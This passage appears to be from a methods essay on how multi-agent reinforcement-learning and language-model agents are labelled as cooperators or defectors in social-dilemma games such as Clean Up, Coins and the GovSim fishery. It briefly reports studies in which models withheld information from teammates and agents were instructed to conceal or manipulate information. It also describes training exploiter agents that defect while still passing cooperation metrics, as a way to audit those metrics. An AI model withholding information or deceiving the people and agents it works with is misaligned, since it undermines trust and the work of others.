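| Unconditional cooperator | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Unconditional defector | defects | defects | defects |
| Reciprocator | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Adaptive reward-maximiser | defects | defects | cooperates |

All three partners are necessary to tell the policies apart. Without the reciprocating partner, a reward-maximiser looks the same as a defector. Without the defecting partner, a reciprocator looks the same as an unconditional cooperator. Without the cooperating partner, a reciprocator looks the same as a reward-maximiser, although only the reward-maximiser exploits a partner that never retaliates.

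A researcher could then reserve the labels "cooperator" and "defector" for policies that stay on the same side of the thresholds with every partner, and describe other policies by how they treat different partners. Mixing reciprocators with unconditional cooperators would also change the result of the payoff test. In the Coins results of Lerer and Peysakhovich, pure cooperators and defectors form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Replacing the pure cooperators with the conditional agent amTFT changes the payoffs to R = 63, S = −14, T = 32 and P = 2, which is a Stag Hunt. The defectors are the same in both cases, but defecting against amTFT earns less than cooperating with it.

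The starting point of a test can matter as much as the partner. Agapiou and colleagues include Clean Up agents that clean only if at least three others are cleaning. In a group of five such agents, once all are cleaning, each sees four others cleaning and continues. If none is cleaning, none starts. Five copies of one policy can therefore look like altruists or free-riders depending on how the episode starts, so a researcher should test the policy from both starting points.

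Some policies do the opposite and clean only when too few others do. Suppose one agent cleans only if at least two others are cleaning, while another cleans only if fewer than two are. In four tests with 0, 1, 2 and 3 other cleaners, each agent cleans in two, so their average scores are equal. The second agent may be more useful, because it cleans when more cleaners are needed and stops when there are enough.

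Doing work that others leave undone may also be self-interested. Guo and colleagues tested for this incentive in *OpenSocialJax* by instructing copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna to cooperate or defect. In their version of Clean Up, a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector did when everyone defected, because apples grow only if someone cleans. An agent that cleans beside four free-riders may therefore be maximising its own reward.

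Players may also refuse to contribute for different reasons. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language models in a group of six, where the other five players follow fixed rules. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with probability p.

| Each partner pays per round | Partners' total | Best total payment for the model |
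|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, because the group can't reach 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 if p is above 0.5, and 0 if it is below |
| 4 | 200 | 0, because the group reaches 120 anyway |

When p is above 0.5, a model that contributes only alongside the middle group is choosing the best response each time, though it may look erratic. Before interpreting a profile, a researcher should work out what a contribution could achieve with each partner.

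### Measuring the response itself

Studies of repeated matrix games offer several ways to summarise a profile. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) measures each type of response against a different partner. An agent's troublemaking rate is how often it defects against a partner that always cooperates, and its exploitability rate is how often it cooperates with one that always defects. Its retaliatory rate is how often it answers a defection with a defection when its partner moves at random. *SODE* (2026) measures how far an agent distinguishes generous partners from extortionate ones, and how much its cooperation falls after a betrayal.

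A random partner is especially useful because ordinary play can make stubbornness look like reciprocity. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates the two by comparing how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let $p_{CD}$ be its probability of cooperating after it cooperated and its partner defected, and define the other three in the same way. The contrasts can be written as

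$$\text{reciprocity} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{CC} + p_{DC}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{CD} + p_{DD}),$$

$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{CC} + p_{CD}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{DC} + p_{DD}).$$

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0, while an agent that always repeats its own last move has a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 1. If two agents that repeat their own moves both start by cooperating, they cooperate for the whole game and look as if they are reciprocating. The language models in the study followed their own previous moves more than their partner's.

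In a Markov game, the researcher first has to divide an episode into periods and decide whether each agent cooperated in each one. The length of these periods affects the result. If they are shorter than the time it takes to walk to the river, an agent that responds promptly to a partner's cleaning may appear not to have responded.

### GameDistill: grouping behaviour automatically

An algorithm might be able to discover different kinds of conduct without a list of them. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed GameDistill for this purpose and tested it on Coins, played on a three-by-three grid. It works as follows:

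1. Two untrained agents play at random. Whenever an agent receives a reward, the program saves the last three states of the game.
2. A neural network learns to predict both agents' rewards and the colour of the coin from each saved sequence. In doing so, it converts the sequence into a list of 100 numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into two groups of similar sequences.
4. For each group, a second network learns which action comes next in a given state. The result is a policy that imitates the group.

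The two groups matched cooperation and defection. To check the policies, Badjatiya and colleagues removed the blue agent and let the red agent follow each policy in turn. It took 8.4% of the blue coins with the cooperative policy and 99.4% with the defecting one. The program found this clear separation without anyone labelling the sequences as cooperative or selfish.

However, the researchers told the algorithm to find two groups, so it could not have reported a third kind of behaviour. They also gave it the coin's colour, which is what separates cooperation from defection in this game. The rewards alone nearly reveal the difference, since only taking the other agent's coin lowers that agent's reward.

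The saved sequences would miss more in other games. In Gathering, a three-state sequence that ends with an apple would usually omit the shots that removed the rival many steps earlier. Cleaning earns no immediate reward, so a player in Clean Up that only cleaned and never picked an apple would produce no sequences. Random play also rarely includes behavior that takes several coordinated steps, such as waiting beside the prey until a partner arrives. GameDistill is therefore good evidence that clustering can recover a simple distinction, but it hasn't been shown to find one the researchers didn't expect.

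### A search procedure

The methods above can be combined into a search for defections that the current measures miss.

1. Fix the policies of the labelled cooperators and train new agents beside them, rewarding each newcomer only for its own return. Repeat this from several starting points. Badjatiya and colleagues did something similar when they trained an agent beside a partner that always cooperated in Coins, and it learned to defect every time.
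2. Compare the partners' returns with what they earn when a known cooperator takes the newcomer's place. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the partners' average return as a way to detect such harm. The newcomers to examine first are those that gain at their partners' expense but still get a cooperative score.
3. Watch the episodes in which the partners lost most, and some ordinary ones for comparison.
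4. Cluster longer stretches of play, including stretches without rewards, and try several numbers of clusters. Use positions and actions as inputs, so that the groups don't simply reproduce differences in reward.
5. Add a measure for each new kind of defection. Check that it doesn't also penalise a specialist cleaner or an agent that punishes overharvesting.
6. Label a fresh set of policies with the new measures and repeat the payoff test separately for each kind of defector. Then prevent the known defections and train new exploiters.

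The last step matters because an agent may combine a known form of defection with an unknown one. Suppose the researcher studies the lake where players can hinder each other, but measures only the harvesting rate and labels any rate below 0.28 as cooperative. A new agent paired with a partner that harvests at 0.25 would learn to hinder it and harvest at about 0.44, earning 0.191. The researcher would label this agent a defector, but might attribute its whole gain to its high harvesting rate. If the researcher instead limits the agent's rate to just under 0.28, it can still earn about 0.167 by hindering its partner, compared with 0.132 without hindering. The agent now scores as cooperative even though its partner loses, so the researcher can see that another measure is needed.

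A similar search can find new forms of cooperation. The researcher trains groups on a shared reward while preventing the familiar form, for example by ending a Wolfpack episode if the wolves meet before either finds the prey. Groups that still achieve a high return must be cooperating in another way.

The search can reasonably stop when several new training runs produce no agent that gains at its partners' expense while passing every measure, though such a policy may still exist. In Externality Mushrooms, selfish agents trained in the full game missed a strategy that would have earned them more, and an exploiter can miss a profitable defection in the same way. Researchers should therefore report how many exploiters they trained, for how long, and from which starting points.

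## What a label lets one say about an agent

A label such as "defector" describes how an agent played. Published claims often go further and describe what the agent wants, what it can do, or how it would treat other partners. An experiment by Leibo and colleagues shows how much these claims can differ from what the label describes.

### Capacity, patience and motive

Leibo and colleagues varied the agents as well as the games, and they suggest that the size of an agent's neural network may be interpreted as its cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

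All the agents in Gathering and Wolfpack were equally selfish, since each learned only from its own reward. The network's size affected what they could learn. In each game, the larger network made the harder behaviour more common, which meant more shooting of rivals in Gathering and more hunting together in Wolfpack. Someone who saw only the Gathering result might therefore wrongly conclude that more capable agents are more selfish, and someone who saw only the Wolfpack result might wrongly conclude that they are less selfish.

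An example with invented numbers shows how one motive can produce both results. In Gathering, suppose an agent collects 40 apples if it picks peacefully. If it attacks its rival, it collects 60 when the attack succeeds and 30 when it fails. In Wolfpack, suppose a wolf gets a reward of 1 for capturing the prey alone. If it waits for its partner, it gets 3 when the joint hunt succeeds and nothing when the prey escapes.

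| Chance that the harder behaviour succeeds | Gathering: attack or pick peacefully | Wolfpack: wait or hunt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 or 40, so the agent is peaceful | 0.6 or 1, so the wolf hunts alone |
| 0.5 | 45 or 40, so the agent attacks | 1.5 or 1, so the wolf waits |

As an agent becomes more skilful, it changes from cooperator to defector in one game and from defector to cooperator in the other, even though it maximises its own reward throughout.

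The metric may also exaggerate the Gathering result, because better aim can raise an agent's beam-use rate without any extra shots. Leibo and colleagues infer their explanation from the opposite effects in the two games. A more direct test would give the smaller networks an aiming aid. If they then fired as often as the larger ones, poor aim would explain the difference.

Agents that discounted the future less defected more in both games, but this result is harder to interpret. In Gathering, the likely reason is that shooting brings its reward late. Suppose a shot gives up one apple now and brings five extra apples 50 steps later. Those five apples are worth about 3.0 apples now with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.4 with a factor of 0.95. This reasoning doesn't carry over to Wolfpack, where waiting for a partner delays the reward, so one would expect patient wolves to cooperate more.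 Without an explanation that covers both games, the result can't be assumed to hold in others.

Leibo and colleagues note that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to psychological factors such as trust or concern for others, and they limit their model to cooperation that arises "by habit".

### Four different claims

Someone who calls an agent cooperative may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

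| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent cooperated here. | Its score over enough episodes, with the setting and partners stated |
| It would cooperate with other partners. | Tests with partners it did not train with, including defectors and conditional cooperators |
| It could have done otherwise. | A test in which removing an obstacle or adding an incentive changes its behaviour |
| It is disposed to cooperate. | Cooperation that continues across partners and settings, even when the agent can defect and would gain by it |

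In the two-harvester example, a selfish player that learned in the poorer lake harvests at 0.25 after moving to the original one. It is restrained there and, because its rate is constant, would be equally restrained with any partner. But if it resumes learning beside a partner that harvests at 0.25, it raises its rate to 0.375 and its catch from 0.125 to 0.141 per step. The first two claims are true of this player, and the fourth is false. The third is true only if "could" includes further learning, because the finished policy always harvests at the same rate. A claim about ability should therefore state what the researcher allows to change, such as the incentives, the instructions or the training.

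*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ability by automating half of a task. Ten copies of a language model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. The instructions told them to maximise the group's revenue. A copy lost nothing by sending a piece, so this was not a social dilemma. Perfect play completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. In one condition, a program made all the requests and the copies only had to answer them. In another, the program answered every request, and the copies had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table shows results as a percentage of perfect play, except in the last column.

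| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Requests answered truthfully in the ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 60% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 66% |

o3 could ask and submit well enough, since it came close to perfect play once the program answered its requests. In the ordinary game, though, it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, which looked like trouble with carrying out the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, answering most automated requests but performing poorly when it had to make the requests.

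Whether o3-mini looks like a cooperator depends on the measure. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but did far worse when the program made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute the shortfall to withholding or delay and rule out technical limitations. I am less sure, because the program asks for every missing piece in every round, and a model that copes with a few requests may fail to keep up with many. They also found that a small bonus for sending information greatly improved the performance of the models that had withheld it, which is better evidence of ability.

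Yadav and colleagues read 8,807 of the private thoughts that the models wrote before acting. They found deliberate decisions to withhold information, but acknowledge that such reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of determining it. To establish a disposition, one would also have to vary how much an agent gives up by helping, which was always nothing in this study.

### Cooperative and defecting harvests in a simulated fishery

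Many studies of language models use GovSim, a simulation in which a group shares a renewable resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its basic rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and each agent privately chooses how many to take. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units. If the stock falls below 5, the resource collapses.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to this game. They also made growth random, multiplying the remaining stock by a factor between 1 and 3. For a stock S, a capacity M, k agents and a growth factor $\rho$, they define a sustainability threshold for each agent's catch:

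$$\psi = \max\left(\frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho},\ 0\right).$$

If all the agents harvest the threshold amount, the stock grows back to capacity or as close to it as possible. A cooperative policy aims to harvest this amount, and a defecting policy harvests more on average. For eight agents, a full lake and a growth factor of 2, the threshold is 6.25 units.

Faulkner and colleagues argue that the game is a sequential social dilemma because any defection eventually destroys the resource. Mutual cooperation then earns the most, since it continues indefinitely. When the resource is doomed, a defector earns slightly more than a cooperator. These payoffs satisfy the social dilemma inequalities through fear alone, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

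However, a small excess doesn't always destroy the lake. Suppose the growth factor is always 2, agents can take fractions of a unit, and each defector takes one unit more than the threshold for the current stock. If d of the eight agents defect, the group leaves 50 − d units after the harvest, which grow back to 100 − 2d. The threshold settles at 6.25 − d/4. For one agent facing seven others who all cooperate or all defect, the payoffs per cycle are R = 6.25, T = 7, S = 4.5 and P = 5.25. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed as well as fear. Even if all eight agents defect, the lake grows back to 84 units every cycle. The game is still a social dilemma with these policies, but for a different reason, and one can't tell from the lake's survival whether anyone defected.

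The threshold also depends on the stock. With 50 units in the lake and a growth factor of 2, the threshold is zero. If eight agents each took 6.25 units, a cooperative catch in a full lake, they would empty this half-full one. Faulkner and colleagues interpret average catches by comparing them with 6.25, the threshold for a full lake.

### Elections and their measured effects

Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations of up to six cycles, using three language models. The groups of agents had no leader, a fixed leader, or a leader elected in each cycle. Leaders proposed a harvesting policy and led the discussion, but each agent chose its own catch. Prompts gave each leader an altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive persona, and gave the other agents neutral personas. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders.

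It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the elections. Each elected-leader group of eight included four candidates with personas, who harvested whether or not they won, while the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, altruistic candidates took only 3 to 5 units per cycle, which would have helped the lake even without a vote. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than elected-leader groups, harvesting an average of 221 units compared with 179. A useful control would keep the same four candidates and choose the leader at random.

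The effect also depends on whether one measures survival or harvest. In the table, "truthful" agents had instructions to be honest about their reasoning, while "deceptive" agents could conceal or manipulate information.

| Model and instruction | Leader | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, truthful | none | 1.9 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, truthful | elected | 4.5 | 179 |
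| GPT-4.1, deceptive | none | 3.4 | 127 |
| GPT-4.1, deceptive | elected | 3.3 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, truthful | none | 5.9 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, truthful | elected | 5.7 | 213 |

Leaderless Gemini groups survived slightly longer than those with elected leaders but harvested little more than half as much. The most destructive group possible, which empties the full lake in the first cycle, gets 100 units, and the leaderless groups harvested only 14% more than that. The averages don't show whether they caught little throughout or took a lot at first and then kept a nearly empty lake from collapsing, but a record of the stock would.

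*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and avoiding overuse. Such a score could hide the weakness of the leaderless Gemini groups. *Theory of Scene* avoids this by reporting survival and total harvest separately.

Survival also depends on the environment. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a version of the fishery in which harvesting alone cannot feed all five agents, so an agent starving in that version is not evidence that any agent overharvested.

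An agent with the same persona prompt can count as a defector in one group and not in another. Individualistic GPT-4o candidates took an average of 7.28 units per cycle in groups with one candidate of each persona, and 5.46 in groups where a second prosocial candidate replaced the competitive one. These averages lie on either side of 6.25, but their margins of error, 0.95 and 0.82, are about as large as their distances from it.

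Faulkner and colleagues also used another language model to classify the leaders' statements by how cooperative they sounded. Among truthful GPT-4o leaders in fixed positions, individualistic and competitive leaders sounded about equally cooperative (0.39 and 0.36), but the competitive ones caught almost four times as much per cycle (about 35 units, compared with about 9).

### When the label comes from the prompt

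Other researchers label agents by their instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked language models to write strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude and then turn them into code. In their resource game, a player extracts either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. Moves and strategies are labelled separately, so one can check whether the labels agree.

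Each strategy was tested against every possible history of a game with four players and seven rounds. There are 5,461 of these if a history records only how many of the three opponents cooperated in each earlier round. This is unusually thorough evidence about how a strategy would respond to other partners. "Collective" strategies prescribed restraint in 51% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 33% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 67% for GPT-5.4 Mini. For "Selfish" strategies, the figures were 28%, 12% and 15%, in the same order. Gemini's "Collective" strategies were only slightly more restrained than Claude's "Selfish" ones.

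However, the averages give late rounds more weight, because many more histories can precede a late round than an early one. The last round accounts for 4,096 of the 5,461 cases, or 75%, so a strategy that shows restraint for six rounds and extracts heavily in the last scores only 25%. This strategy maximises the group's total, because fish left after the final round are worth nothing, yet it would score below Claude's "Selfish" average. Willis and colleagues point out that their measure is most sensitive to the final round, and they avoid the problem by plotting cooperation round by round.

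Gemini's strategies achieved good results in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64, even an entirely "Collective" group reached only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. A developer who tested only small groups would have overestimated how well these strategies cooperate.

Prompting agents to be altruistic can harm the group. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that altruistic agents in a rich environment sometimes harvested too little and starved, and that smaller models often survived longer when prompted to be selfish. Labeling agents by their prompts identifies the altruists correctly, in the sense that they took less for themselves, but labeling by survival would class these agents as the less successful cooperators.

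### Depletion that benefits nobody

Overharvesting doesn't always benefit the agent that does it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of extraction. This is a lack of skill, similar to that in Externality Mushrooms, where selfish agents failed to learn a more profitable strategy.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for such failures. Four copies of a language model shared a renewable energy reserve. Each was instructed to maintain its own electricity supply, and none could communicate or see what the others had withdrawn. All three models tested preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed the fastest rate at which it could replenish. When demand was higher, they drew it down and left themselves with less energy later.

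The researchers then calculated what ideal decision-makers would do in two cases: one maximising the value of the service to the whole group, and four separate users each maximising its own. With a discount factor of 0.95, even the selfish users sustained the reserve, as did the group maximiser, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a coordination failure and compare the group to "impatient optimisers". They apply this description only to the path of the reserve. It doesn't establish that any one model values the future less, since a model that miscalculated could produce the same path.

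In the two-harvester example, if both players harvest at 0.45, each earns 0.045 per step, but either could earn 0.076 by dropping to 0.275. A behaviour metric would reasonably label a player at 0.45 a defector because it harms its partner. But the player also harms itself, so calling it greedy would misdescribe the problem. A researcher can detect this with a similar check, comparing the agent's return with the best return available against the same partners.

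### Measuring mutual cooperation in Clean Up

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* claims that agents learn to cooperate if they value other agents' returns and an equal distribution of returns. The study trained pairs of agents in Clean Up and labelled an agent a "Cleaner" if it averaged at least 50 cleaning actions per 1,000-step episode, and a "Free rider" otherwise.

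In a hard version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, nine of the ten pairs trained with these preferences consisted of two Cleaners. All ten purely selfish pairs had one Cleaner and one Free rider, so ten selfish agents earned the cooperative label. They presumably cleaned because they needed apples and nobody else was cleaning. The label correctly describes their behavior, but it is not evidence that they cared about their partners.

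The results are less clear in the normal version, where the beam always works. Six of ten pairs with the new preferences had two Cleaners, compared with three of ten pairs of agents averse to inequality. A difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance almost one time in five. The same threshold also corresponds to different amounts of cleaning in the two versions. An agent that fires 80 times with the unreliable beam cleans about as much as one that fires 40 times with the reliable beam, but only the first is labelled a Cleaner.

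A second measure describes how evenly two agents share the work. If they perform $L_1$ and $L_2$ cleaning actions, it is

$$M = 1 - \frac{|L_1 - L_2|}{L_1 + L_2}.$$

The evenness score equals 1 when the two agents split the cleaning equally and 0 when one agent does all of it. In the hard version, agents with the new preferences averaged 0.74, which corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37. Agents trained on a shared reward, the average of their individual rewards, scored 0. The two groups cleaned almost equally often, with 30 cleaning actions per 100 steps for pairs with the new preferences and 28 for pairs with the shared reward. The hard version therefore gives good evidence that both agents clean under the new preferences, but only weak evidence that they clean more in total than agents with a shared reward. Pairs with the new preferences also earned more reward, 0.31 per step compared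 with 0.18.

### What a report should contain

Readers can judge such claims for themselves if a study reports the following:

1. **The metric's formula**, including the steps or opportunities in its denominator.
2. **The thresholds**, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing the payoffs.
3. **The source of the policies**, including the reward and the number of independent training runs or, for a language model, its version and full prompt.
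4. **The partners** in each test, and whether they trained with the agent.
5. **The empirical payoff matrix**, with uncertainty that covers differences between training runs as well as between episodes.
6. **The sensitivity to thresholds**, meaning the range over which the result holds.
7. **Known errors of the label**, such as defections that it misses or punishment that it mistakes for aggression.

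The Clean Up study meets some of these requirements.

| Item | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Formula | cleaning actions per episode, with separate formulas for total labour and its evenness |
| Thresholds | a single threshold of 50 actions, with no unlabelled middle |
| Source of policies | ten training runs per method, each of 50,000 episodes |
| Partners | the partner from the same training run |
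| Payoff matrix | none |
| Sensitivity to thresholds | none, though the evenness measure partly compensates |
| Known errors | the stated limitations concern the training method, not the label |

The missing payoff matrix matters most, because the published averages don't show that an agent gains by free-riding. In the hard version, the selfish pairs earned a total of 0.12 per step with an equality score of 0.34, or about 0.10 for the Free rider and 0.02 for the Cleaner. The agents with the new preferences averaged about 0.155 each, more than the selfish Free riders.

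That comparison can't settle the matter, since the selfish Free riders played only with selfish Cleaners, and these pairs cleaned less in total. To test it, the researchers would need to pair a selfish Free rider with a Cleaner trained with the new preferences. If the Free rider earned more than 0.155, it would have gained by exploiting a cooperator. If it earned less, there would be no greed with these policies, and the researchers would have to look for fear by comparing a lone Cleaner with two Free riders. The training runs had already produced the policies needed for both tests.
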